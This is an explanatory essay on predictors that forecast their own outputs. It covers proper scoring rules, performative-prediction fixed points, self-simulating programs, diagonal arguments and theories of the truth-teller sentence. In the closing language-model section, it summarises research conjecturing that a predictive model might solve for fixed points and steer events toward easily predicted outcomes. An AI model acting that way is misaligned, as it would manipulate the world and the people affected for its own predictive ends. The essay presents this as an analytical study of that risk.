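# Predictors That Forecast Their Own Outputs

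## Predictions, scores and fixed points

A machine is asked, "Which word will you print next, red or blue?" and replies by printing one of the two words. Whichever word it prints, the prediction is correct.

A predictor is a system built or trained to state what an observer will see, usually as probabilities, and judged by its accuracy. Normally, something outside the predictor determines whether it was right. For example, a weather service's forecast of a 70% chance of rain doesn't affect whether it rains. In self-prediction, a predictor forecasts its own output. If a machine predicts whether it will print "red" or "blue" by printing one of those words, either word is correct, so judging it by accuracy doesn't favor either one. The sentence "this sentence is true" poses a related problem in logic, because a reader can call it true or false without contradiction. In the 1920s, economists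 asked a similar question about whether a published forecast could stay accurate after the public reacted to it. Work on AI predictors borrows much of its mathematics from the answer they eventually found.

### Language models as predictors

The best-known predictors of this sort are language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

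A model that predicts the next token can also generate text. A program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program draws "all", the model's next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" a probability of 0.17. The program draws again from that distribution and repeats the process until the passage ends.

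A language model therefore makes its forecasts in two rather different situations. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed it text that already exists. The next word is there on the page whatever probability the model gives it. In generation the model's own distribution produces the next word. If the model assigns 0.7 to "red" and the program draws from the distribution unaltered, then "red" really does have a 0.7 chance of appearing and the forecast is exactly right. Had the model assigned 0.2, that would have been exactly right as well. (Many systems first sharpen the distribution through a setting called temperature, and the printed word then follows somewhat different odds from the ones the model computed.)

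### The logarithmic score

Comparing probability forecasts requires a way to score them. The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 for rain scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it stays dry. The best possible score is 0, for an outcome forecast with certainty. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving 0.01 to something that then happens scores −4.61, and giving it 0 scores minus infinity.

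The logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. If the training text in the example above continues with "all", the loss at that word is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "that" more likely after similar beginnings.

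The score has one property that matters more than the rest. A forecaster who wants the best score on average should report the probability that he or she actually believes. To see why, let q be the true probability of rain and p the probability the forecaster reports. The average score is

E(p) = q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to p is

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

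The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the average score peaks only at p = q. With q = 0.8, an honest report averages −0.50, exaggerating to 0.9 averages −0.54, and hedging at 0.6 averages −0.59.

Not every score rewards honest reports. The simplest alternative pays the forecaster p if it rains and 1 − p if it doesn't. With q = 0.8, an honest report earns 0.68 on average, while a report of 1 earns 0.80. To maximize the average payment, the forecaster should therefore report 1 whenever rain is more likely than not. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest report always does at least as well on average as any other. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if the maximum is unique. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, while the linear payment is not proper.

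*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. His rule, which is also strictly proper, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). The forecasting site Good Judgement Open scores its users with the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Most recent papers, including this review, flip the sign and treat the score as a penalty to minimize, which makes no substantive difference.

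The average score also splits into two parts, and the split shows what the proof takes for granted:

E(p) = −H(q) − D(q, p)

H(q) is the entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest when q = 1/2 and zero when q is 0 or 1. D(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. A weather forecaster can't change the entropy of tomorrow's rain, so the only way to score better is to reduce the divergence, which reaches zero when the forecaster reports q. This argument assumes that the report doesn't affect q. If the report can change q, it can also change the entropy, and reporting honestly is no longer guaranteed to give the best score.

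### Response functions and fixed points

Many forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, so it shows the clip prominently, and the visitor watches it. A traffic service reports that a road is clear, and drivers fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of how such forecasts behave in machine learning, describes the effect with a response function f, which maps a forecast p to the probability f(p) that holds once the forecast is issued. A fixed point is a forecast that is correct once issued, so that f(p) = p.

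Three simple response functions cover most cases. In the first, f(p) = 0.3 for every p. This is ordinary forecasting, where the chance of rain is 30% regardless of the forecast, so 0.3 is the only correct answer.

In the second case, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. For example, a newspaper might print the chance that a concert will sell out, and readers might hurry to buy tickets when the figure is high. The actual chance is 20% if the newspaper prints 0 and 80% if it prints 1. A correct forecast must satisfy p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 0.2 and p = 0.5.

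In the third case, f(p) = p. The probability of the outcome always equals the forecast, so every number from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. This happens when a language model assigns a probability to "red" as its next word and that word is then drawn with that probability. This case is called unconstrained self-prediction.

| Forecast p | f(p) = 0.3 | f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p | f(p) = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
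| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the concert example, repeated correction moves the forecast towards the fixed point. Suppose the newspaper starts by printing 0.8, finds that the chance is really 0.68, prints that instead, finds 0.608, and carries on. Each correction leaves 60% of the previous distance from 0.5, so the forecasts approach the fixed point from any start, because the slope of f, 0.6, is less than 1. More generally, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one fixed point if a change in the forecast always produces a change in the outcome that is smaller by at least some fixed proportion. In the third example the slope is exactly 1, and repeated correction changes nothing, since a forecast of 0.8 makes the chance 0.8.

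Between one correct forecast and all of them lie cases with several. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, while depositors read the paper before deciding whether to withdraw their money. They choose the response function

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecast of 0.3 is wrong, because the true chance is then about 0.25. A forecast of 0.1 is right, and so is a forecast of 0.9. The depositors would care very much which of the two the paper printed, and a check of the forecast against what followed would find no fault with either.

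### Why a correct public forecast can exist

It is not obvious that a forecast can be correct if it changes the outcome it predicts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, partly because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. The worry is that if the forecaster adjusts the figure to allow for the public's reaction, the public will react to the new figure, which will require another adjustment, and so on endlessly.

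Two papers from 1954 examined whether a prediction can still come true when publishing it changes events. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) considers market prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon considers election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or towards the underdog. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account, the argument starts by distinguishing a private prediction, which has no effect because nobody hears it, from a public one, which can change events. A public prediction can still come true if the response function is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps.

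When the forecast is a single probability, a graph is enough to prove that a continuous function f has a fixed point. The graph of f lies in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. Fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph cannot start below the diagonal, because no probability is less than 0, and it cannot end above the diagonal, because no probability exceeds 1. Since f is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere. With three outcomes, such as a race between three candidates, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and with more outcomes they fill a higher-dimensional equivalent. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers these cases. It states that any continuous function from such a figure into itself maps at least one point to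 itself.

A forecaster who knows how the public will respond can find a fixed point even if repeated corrections never converge. Suppose the public tries to defeat the forecast, so that publishing a probability p makes the actual probability f(p) = 1 − p. Correcting 0.8 gives 0.2, and correcting 0.2 gives 0.8 again, forever. But 0.5 is a fixed point, and a forecaster who knows f can solve for it and publish it the first time.

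An accurate public forecast can differ from an accurate private one. In an invented election, a candidate would get 48% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Voters favor likely winners, so each percentage point by which the published figure falls short of 50% lowers the candidate's share by a fifth of a point. A pollster who publishes 48% will be slightly wrong, because the candidate then gets 47.6%. A published forecast of 47.5% would be correct.

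Knowing f is difficult, though. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation in it, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. If the poll moves voters only half as much, the correct figure is about 47.8%. A correct forecast may therefore exist that no forecaster will ever find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

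Finding the forecast has since become easier. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently produce correct forecasts from observed outcomes without knowing the response function beforehand, even if that function has jumps. However, the forecaster must randomise, and forecasts now count as correct if they pass a chosen set of statistical tests. Suppose an event is certain when the forecast is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise. No single forecast is a fixed point, but if a forecaster publishes 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half, the event will happen half the time, and the forecasts will pass a test too coarse to separate 0.49 from 0.51. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every test in the chosen set while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, so correctness in this sense is a fairly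 weak requirement.

Jumps are also behind an objection to Simon's argument. John Barrow, of the University of Sussex, wrote in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems such as choices. This seems too strong an objection to election forecasting. Each voter makes a yes-or-no choice, but a poll forecasts a share of millions of votes, and that share can move almost smoothly as the published figure moves. The objection is much stronger against a machine that must answer with a single word, "red" or "blue". There is nothing between those two forecasts for a continuous curve to pass through, so the theorem does not guarantee that either is correct.

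## When a question about one's own output has any answer, one answer or none

Suppose a machine forecasts which of two words, "red" or "blue", will appear on a screen. If the forecast is a single word and the outcome involves no chance, the forecast can relate to the outcome in only four ways.

| Response | Word after forecast "red" | Word after forecast "blue" | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
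| Match the forecast | red | blue | both |
| Always red | red | red | "red" |
| Always blue | blue | blue | "blue" |
| Reverse the forecast | blue | red | neither |

A question about a machine's own output can have any answer, one answer or none. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how to use language models safely as predictors, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn that if a model comes to treat its task as predicting itself, "essentially any output is a valid prediction", because whatever it outputs is a good prediction of what it would output. But "what it would output" could mean the word the model is printing now, the word another run of the model prints elsewhere, or the word the model prints later with the forecast in front of it. The claim holds without further conditions only for the word the model is printing now.

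### When the forecast is the output

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines asking an oracle what answer it is about to display on its output channel. The oracle cannot get this wrong, since whatever it displays is the correct answer. In the same way, a machine asked "Which word are you printing, red or blue?" is right whichever of the two words it prints.

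The equivalent for probabilities is unconstrained self-prediction, where the machine gives "red" a probability p and a program then draws the word with that probability. For every p to be correct, the program must use exactly the probabilities the machine computed. Many systems adjust them first. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so

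f(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

A forecast of 0.7 then produces "red" 84% of the time, so the forecast is wrong. The adjustment squares the odds p/(1 − p), and the only odds that equal their own square are 0, 1 and infinity. The correct forecasts are therefore 0, 0.5 and 1. Any other positive temperature except 1 gives the same three. So a routine setting reduces the correct forecasts from an interval to three points, but requiring accuracy still doesn't determine which one the predictor gives.

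### When the forecast is about another run

Suppose someone opens many fresh sessions with a language model and asks it to print "red" or "blue", and it prints "red" in 80% of them. In a separate session, the same person asks the model how often it prints "red" when it gets that request. The other sessions never receive this forecast, so it can't affect them, just as a weather forecast can't affect the rain. The actual frequency f(p) is therefore 0.8 for every forecast p, and 0.8 is the only correct forecast. The answer depends on the model's own dispositions, but it is fixed before the model makes the forecast. Experiments on whether language models can predict themselves use this setup because the models' forecasts can turn out wrong.

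The situation changes if the later run has the forecast in its input. This happens with language models, which produce each token by running again on all the text so far. If a model writes "The next word I print will be red", a later run takes that sentence as input and computes the next word, which could be "blue".

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, analyse a similar case. A forecaster must write down 0 or 1 before a referendum, and a voter finds out what the forecaster wrote. Either number is correct if the voter always goes along with the forecast, and neither is if the voter always does the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers regard the compliant voter as an exception and expect most forecasts that influence their own targets to have no solution. That seems too pessimistic here, because the forecast makes a difference in only two rows of the table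 above, and in one of them every forecast is correct.

Real systems may also respond inconsistently. Suppose the later run complies in a fraction c of cases, printing "red" with the forecast probability p. In a fraction d it defies the forecast and prints "red" with probability 1 − p. In the remaining fraction i it ignores the forecast and prints "red" with some probability r of its own. Then

f(p) = cp + d(1 − p) + ir,

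and setting f(p) = p gives

p = (d + ir) / (2d + i).

If 60% of runs comply with the forecast, 10% defy it and 30% ignore it with r = 0.3, the only correct forecast is 0.38. The formula breaks down only if every run complies (d = i = 0), which is also the only case in which every forecast is correct.

Near that limit, though, the single correct forecast is hard to detect. If 99% of runs comply and 1% ignore the forecast, again with r = 0.3, the only correct forecast is 0.3. But a forecast of 0.9 makes the true probability 0.894, and an observer would need about 10,000 trials for that gap of 0.006 to reach two standard errors. A language model that has just announced a word is probably near this limit, because people who announce a word in writing usually go on to write it.

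### When the target is a copy or a similar system

A forecast can also be linked to the outcome it predicts without influencing it. Suppose two computers run the same deterministic program, and each is asked, "Which word will the other computer print, red or blue?" Either answer would be correct, because both computers print the same word. Rummens and Cuypers explain this kind of dependence by a shared causal history. The forecast and the outcome both follow from the same earlier conditions, so neither has to influence the other.

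If the second computer receives a different prompt, such as "Print a colour", the first computer's forecast can be wrong because the program may respond differently to that prompt. Randomness can also make the forecast wrong. If each computer draws "red" independently with probability p, their words match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.82 when p = 0.9. A forecast that "red" has probability p is still exactly right, but a single-word forecast is guaranteed to be right only if both computers use the same random numbers.

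Successors are harder to judge. A company might retrain a model and find that the old and new versions both print "red" 95% of the time. This doesn't show that one answer depends on the other. Two thermometers in the same room also agree, but warming one doesn't change the other's reading. If a stray character in the old model's prompt led it to forecast that the new model would print "blue", the new model would still usually print "red", so the forecast would usually be wrong.

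Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor could treat another AI's output as highly correlated with its own, which they call "essentially isomorphic" to a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is true if whatever changes the forecast would also change the other system's answer. Frequent agreement isn't enough, because two systems can agree just by having the same habits. Partial dependence isn't enough either. If the other system's answer follows the forecast 90% of the time and otherwise comes from its own habits, the formula above gives only one correct forecast, which those habits alone determine.

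Identical code is not the right test for a tie. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, discuss programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. A program called CliqueBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if that code is identical to its own, so two slightly different versions of CliqueBot defect against each other. Cooper and colleagues prefer programs that run their opponents and respond to what those opponents do. In a forecasting program, too, rewording a comment in the code changes none of the answers, while altering one instruction might change only the answer to the question about red and blue.

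### When the machine does the opposite

Ismael describes a box that is shown a forecast of which of its two lights, red or green, it will flash, and then flashes the other one. A short computer program could do the same with the words "red" and "blue". No single-word forecast shown to such a device can be correct. In a version with no delay between forecast and outcome, she asks the oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "yes", the answer is not "no", so "yes" is wrong. If it displays "no", the answer is "no", so it should have displayed "yes".

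Better information doesn't help the forecaster. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that a forecaster falls back on a default when it can find no correct forecast. If the default is "blue", an outside observer can work out that the forecaster will print "blue" and the device will print "red". The forecaster can work this out too, but if it printed "red", the device would print "blue". A faster computer wouldn't help either, as long as the forecaster must give its forecast before the device acts.

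Whether a probability forecast can be correct depends on how the device responds to it. If p is the forecast probability of "red" and the device prints "red" with probability 1 − p, then a forecast of 0.5 is correct. If the device prints "blue" whenever p is above 0.5 and "red" otherwise, the actual probability of "red" drops from 1 to 0 as p passes 0.5 and never equals p, so no forecast from 0 to 1 is correct.

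Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an epidemic version of the same example. If the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. They propose forecasting the outcome under each policy, here few cases with distancing and many without. Both statements are true whatever the government does. For the device, the equivalent forecast is "It will print blue if the published figure is above 0.5, and red otherwise." That is correct and useful, but no one can tell from it which word to expect.

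### Simulating oneself

One way to forecast a program's output is to run the program and see what it prints. If a program uses this method to answer "Which word will you print?", it starts a copy of itself, which gets the same question and starts another copy, and so on. No copy ever prints anything, even though whichever word the program printed would have been a correct answer. A question can therefore have correct answers that a given procedure never finds.

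A program can avoid the regress by ending the chain of simulations at random. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier program of Oesterheld's that does this in the prisoner's dilemma. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and does whatever the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without starting a new simulation, and its answer passes back up the chain.

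The same trick works for a program forecasting its own word. Let it print "red" with probability ε, and otherwise run a copy of itself and print whatever the copy prints. With ε = 0.1, the chain contains nine copies on average and reaches 50 about once in 200 runs. When the last copy prints "red", every program above it prints "red" too. The chance q of "red" satisfies

q = ε + (1 − ε)q,

so q = 1 for any ε above zero. If the programmer had chosen "blue" as the default, the program would always print "blue". Both versions forecast themselves perfectly. The default alone carries out the selection, and making it rarer doesn't weaken its effect. By contrast, if each program printed the opposite of what its copy printed, q would be 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.53, and the default would hardly matter.

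Random stopping can fail if a program has to simulate two others. If ε is the probability of stopping, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is 1.8 when ε = 0.1, so the number of simulations tends to grow. To prevent this, Cooper and colleagues give the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that fixes the depth at the start. Each simulated program receives a smaller depth than the one that started it, so the process has to end.

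Many programs don't need to simulate themselves to predict their outputs. A program that always prints "red" can contain a stored note that it prints "red". The physicist Seth Lloyd's argument in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) concerns methods that must work for every possible decision-maker. As *Free agency and determinism* (2021) recounts, Lloyd argues that any general method for working out whether a given machine reaches a decision within a time T, and what it decides, must take longer than T for some decisions. Lloyd suggests that this explains why people feel free, since they can't generally know what they will decide without a process that takes at least as long as deciding.

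Ismael objects that computing time is irrelevant, because even if someone could forecast a decision instantly, the person making it could hear the forecast and do something else. This obstacle arises only if the forecast reaches the decision-maker in time, whereas Lloyd's limit applies even if the decision-maker never learns of the forecast.

### Why no program predicts every program

The diagonal argument shows that every predictor fails on some program, however much time the predictor has. *Undecidability everywhere?* presents the argument for programs that either stop or run forever, but it also works for programs that print "red" or "blue".

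Suppose there were a program called PREDICT that could read any program and its input, always return a colour, and be right whenever the program prints one. A programmer could then use it to build another program, which *Computational Theory of Biological Function I* calls SPITE. SPITE works as follows:

1. It reads the text of some program B.
2. It asks PREDICT which colour B prints when B's own text is its input.
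3. It prints the other colour.

Now the programmer gives SPITE its own text. In step 2, SPITE runs PREDICT to find out what SPITE prints when it reads its own text. SPITE then prints "blue" if PREDICT returns "red", and "red" if PREDICT returns "blue". PREDICT is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

The name comes from a table with a row and a column for every program. Each cell shows what the row's program prints when it reads the text of the column's program, so the diagonal shows what each program prints when it reads its own text. SPITE's row would have to reverse every colour on the diagonal, including the one in its own row, which is impossible.

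PREDICT fails even with unlimited computing time, and it still fails with a deadline. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) considers a predictor built into a system that runs experiments, where a forecast can affect the experiment it describes. It proves that no deterministic predictor with a deadline is right about every procedure in a class that allows such feedback. The paper credits Wolpert with the general result and attributes the limit to self-reference rather than to quantum randomness.

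The argument shows that a universal predictor fails on some program that contains it, but not that a predictor must be wrong about its own output. For example, a program that answers "Which word are you printing?" with "red" is right, because "red" is the word it prints. The argument also doesn't show how often predictors fail, since it constructs only one counterexample for each.

Randomness partly solves the predictor's problem. *Computational Theory of Biological Function I* states that if a program like SPITE prints answers of a fixed length, some randomised predictor can match its outputs statistically, however often SPITE consults it. With two colours, PREDICT can toss a fair coin. SPITE runs PREDICT and prints the other colour, so it also prints "red" half the time, and the long-run frequencies match exactly. But the published forecast matches SPITE's word only half the time if SPITE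 makes its own fresh run of PREDICT, and never if SPITE sees the published forecast itself.

### Training text and generated text

In pretraining, the text already contains the next token, so a language model's forecast can be wrong, and training corrects it. When the model generates text with unadjusted probabilities, it is doing unconstrained self-prediction, and every forecast is correct because the program draws the next token using those probabilities. The model produces them by applying the same learned calculations to the text so far, none of which has to compare the probabilities with the resulting frequencies or look for a fixed point.

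The probability a model gives "red" after "The fire engine was" can be read as an estimate of how often "red" follows those words in the kind of text the developers collected, or of how likely the model is to print "red" on this run. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.2, it is probably wrong about the collected text but exactly right about its own output. Training rewards accurate estimates about the collected text, and a model can go on making those estimates when it generates text.

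Hubinger and colleagues point out that training doesn't guarantee this. A model's forecasts never influence its training text, so training doesn't reward the model for taking their influence into account. Training doesn't penalise the model for expecting such influence either, because the text contains no cases in which a forecast should have affected the outcome but didn't. The model's behaviour once its forecasts can affect outcomes depends on how it generalises.

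A model might also recognise text it wrote earlier. The factors of a very large number, for example, are easier to check than to find. If the model prints two supposed factors and a later run multiplies them and gets the wrong product, the error is evidence about where the text came from. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the later run could continue. It could predict what would follow if the text had appeared on the internet, which ties the answer to something outside the model. Or, since the model wrote the text, it could treat whatever it would write next as the most likely continuation, which leaves the answer open. They expect developers to discourage the second approach for commercial reasons, since a model that predicted whatever it was about to say would be of little use.

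They are more concerned about models that forecast events in the world and work out how their own forecasts will affect those events. Such a model might stop the regress at some depth, or start from an assumed distribution over its forecasts. They consider solving for a fixed point more dangerous, because the model could then steer events towards outcomes that are easy to predict. These are conjectures about how a model might generalise. Ordinary next-token generation requires none of these methods.

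## The truth-teller sentence and ungrounded self-reference

Logicians call the sentence "this sentence is true" the truth-teller. It is true on one condition, that it is true. If we call it true, it meets that condition, and if we call it false, it doesn't, so either answer is correct.

The liar is the sentence "this sentence is false". It is true if and only if it is false. Ismael creates the same structure by asking the oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no".

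The truth-teller sentence has attracted far less attention than the liar because it only leaves a choice open, while the liar leads to a contradiction. Unconstrained self-prediction also leaves a choice open, and logicians have worked out in some detail what narrows such a choice and what doesn't.

### Kripke's construction

Alfred Tarski thought the liar paradox showed that a language can't contain its own word for "true". The standard remedy that grew out of his work is a stack of languages, each with a word for "true" that applies only to sentences in the languages below it. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, objected that English has one word "true", and that speakers usually can't tell which level of the stack their use of it would need to belong to. For example, a critic who says that everything Nixon said about Watergate is false may not know whether Nixon was talking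 about a burglary or about whether Haldeman's claim that Dean had lied was true.

Kripke kept a single word "true" and allowed some sentences to have no truth value. He imagined teaching the word to someone who didn't know it. The learner follows one rule, which is to call a sentence true when they would assert it and false when they would deny it. They start by calling no sentence true or false, then apply the rule repeatedly.

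Five sentences are enough to see how this works. A dash marks a sentence that has no value yet.

| Name | Sentence | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow is white. | – | true | true | true | true |
| Report | Snow is true. | – | – | true | true | true |
| Either | Report is true or Truth-teller is true. | – | – | – | true | true |
| Truth-teller | Truth-teller is true. | – | – | – | – | – |
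| Liar | Liar is false. | – | – | – | – | – |

On the first pass, the learner looks at some snow and calls Snow true. Report depends on the value of Snow, which was still blank when the pass began, so the learner can't evaluate Report until the second pass. On the third pass, it can call Either true without knowing the value of Truth-teller, because an "or" sentence is true as soon as one of its parts is true. Truth-teller and Liar never get values, because the learner would need to know each one's value before assigning it. The fourth pass and all later passes therefore change nothing.

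Kripke calls this stopping place a fixed point, because applying the rule again gives back the values the learner already had. A forecast p with f(p) = p is a fixed point in the same sense, although Kripke's fixed points assign values to every sentence in a language and a forecast is a single number.

The process must stop because a pass can fill blanks but never change existing values. In richer languages it may take infinitely many passes. An example is the endless series "Snow is white", "The previous sentence is true", "The previous sentence is true", and so on. Each sentence in the series gets its value after finitely many passes, but "Every sentence in the series is true" is still blank after any finite number of passes. Kripke therefore adds a stage that combines the results of all the finite passes, and the learner continues from there until the rule can decide no more sentences.

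The values the learner reaches from a blank start make up the least fixed point. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value at this fixed point and ungrounded if it doesn't. Snow, Report and Either are grounded, while Truth-teller and Liar are ungrounded.

### Fixed points that give the truth-teller a value

The truth-teller and the liar behave differently only when the learner starts with something other than blanks. If the learner starts by arbitrarily calling Truth-teller true, the rule keeps it true, and the other sentences fill in as before. If the learner starts by calling it false, it stays false. A starting value for Liar doesn't last, because the rule immediately reverses it.

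These five sentences therefore have exactly three fixed points. Truth-teller is true in one, false in another and blank in the least fixed point. Snow, Report and Either are true in all three, while Liar is always blank. Kripke calls a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point, so the liar is paradoxical and the truth-teller isn't. He regards the choice of a value for the truth-teller as arbitrary.

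Ungrounded sentences don't always leave a choice of truth value, though. Kripke's example is the sentence "Either this sentence or its negation is true." If we start with no truth values assigned, it never gets one. But if it were false, its negation would be true, which would make the sentence itself true. Some fixed points make it true, and none makes it false.

To separate such cases from the truth-teller, Kripke calls a fixed point intrinsic if none of its values conflicts with a value in any other fixed point. The largest intrinsic fixed point assigns as many values as possible without making an arbitrary choice. The "either" sentence is true in it, but the truth-teller still has no value, as Melvin Fitting points out. Giving the truth-teller a value therefore requires a choice that is not determined by the facts or the rule for "true".

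Whether a sentence is grounded often depends on facts that its speaker doesn't know. Suppose Jones's only statement about Watergate is that most of Nixon's statements about it are false. Nixon has made equal numbers of true and false statements about Watergate, plus one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones is right, the extra statement is true, so most of Nixon's statements are true and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, the extra statement is false, so most of Nixon's statements are false and Jones is right. If Jones had said "true" instead of "false", the two statements together would have formed a truth-teller. Both statements are worded normally, and Kripke concludes that no test of grammar or meaning will filter out the troublesome sentences in advance.

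The facts can also determine whether sentences that refer to each other are true. In another of Kripke's cases, Dean claims that everything Nixon said about Watergate is false, and Nixon claims the same about Dean. If Dean has made one other true statement about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false. Dean's claim is then true if the rest of Nixon's statements about Watergate were false, and false otherwise.

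### Revising a starting guess

Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap did without truth-value gaps. In their revision theory, a reasoner guesses which sentences are true, works out which would be true if the guess were right, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that whether the reasoner first guesses that the truth-teller is true or that it isn't, every later step gives the same verdict. The verdict on the liar flips at every step.

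A published forecast that was repeatedly corrected followed the same pattern. It did not change when f(p) = p, and it alternated between high and low when the public did the opposite of what it read.

Revision also assigns truth values to some circular statements that Kripke's learner leaves undecided. Suppose Ann states that Ben or Cal is telling the truth, Ben states that Ann is, and Cal states that Ann isn't. Most people would reason that Ann is either telling the truth or not, so either Ben or Cal is right, which makes Ann right. Then Ben is right too, and Cal is wrong. Kripke's learner can't begin this argument, because evaluating each statement requires first evaluating another. A reasoner who makes revisions reaches the intuitive verdict within three steps from any starting guess.

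The encyclopedia states the general pattern as a theorem about three small languages, in which every sentence must be either true or false. A language containing Ann's circle has exactly one consistent assignment of truth values, one containing only the truth-teller has exactly two, and one containing the liar has none. Ann's circle resembles the newspaper's concert forecast, where 0.5 was the only correct figure even though forecast and outcome depended on each other.

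Gupta and Belnap don't assign the truth-teller a truth value, concluding only that it is neither true from every starting guess nor false from every starting guess. This helps them keep a principle that many philosophers find attractive, the supervenience of semantics, which says that the ordinary facts and the meanings of the other words together determine what is true. Kripke's theory seems to break this principle, since the same facts are compatible with three acceptable treatments of the truth-teller. Gupta and Belnap argue that the facts fix the rule for revising guesses, and that this rule is the whole meaning of "true". Aladdin Yaqūb uses the same mathematics but concludes that the ordinary facts don't fully determine what is true, because revision can't begin until someone supplies a starting guess.

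### Does the truth-teller have a truth value?

Philosophers disagree about whether the truth-teller is true or false. *Paradoxical hypodoxes* (Billon, 2018) lists authors who hold that it is true, false, neither or both.

Roy Sorensen offers a way to keep ordinary two-valued logic. *Review of “Vagueness and Contradiction”*, which discusses his book, describes a card with the same sentence on each side: "The sentence on the other side of this card is false." If both sentences have truth values, one is true and the other is false. But nothing about the card makes one sentence true rather than the other. Sorensen accepts that one of them is true anyway, without anything that makes it true. On this view, the truth-teller could also have a definite truth value that no investigation would uncover.

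The view that the truth-teller has a hidden truth value has a serious drawback. When a truth is unknown, such as how many hairs Caesar had on his head, people can usually at least describe what fact would settle the question. There is no such fact to describe for the truth-teller, and the main reason to believe it has a hidden value is that two-valued logic requires one.

Chris Mortensen and Graham Priest argued in 1981 that the truth-teller is a genuine paradox. According to Billon, they reasoned that there is no proof that the sentence is true and no proof that it is false, which is a reason to think it is neither, but there is a proof that it is one or the other. The weak step is inferring that the sentence has no truth value because there is no proof of either one. Sorensen would reject that inference, while a believer in truth-value gaps would reject the proof that the sentence is either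 true or false.

Billon also thinks the truth-teller is a paradox, or nearly as much of one as the liar, but for a different reason. He compares it to definitions of numbers. The equation a = 2a − 1 picks out the number 1. The equation b = b + b² + 1 picks out no real number, because b² would have to be −1, and c = c picks out every number. Nobody finds the last two paradoxical, because nobody had any reason to expect them to pick out exactly one number. The truth-teller has the form of c = c, but it is a grammatical sentence that everyone understands, so it ought to pick out a single sentence with one meaning and one truth value. According to Billon, that expectation contradicts the fact that both truth and falsity satisfy the definition.

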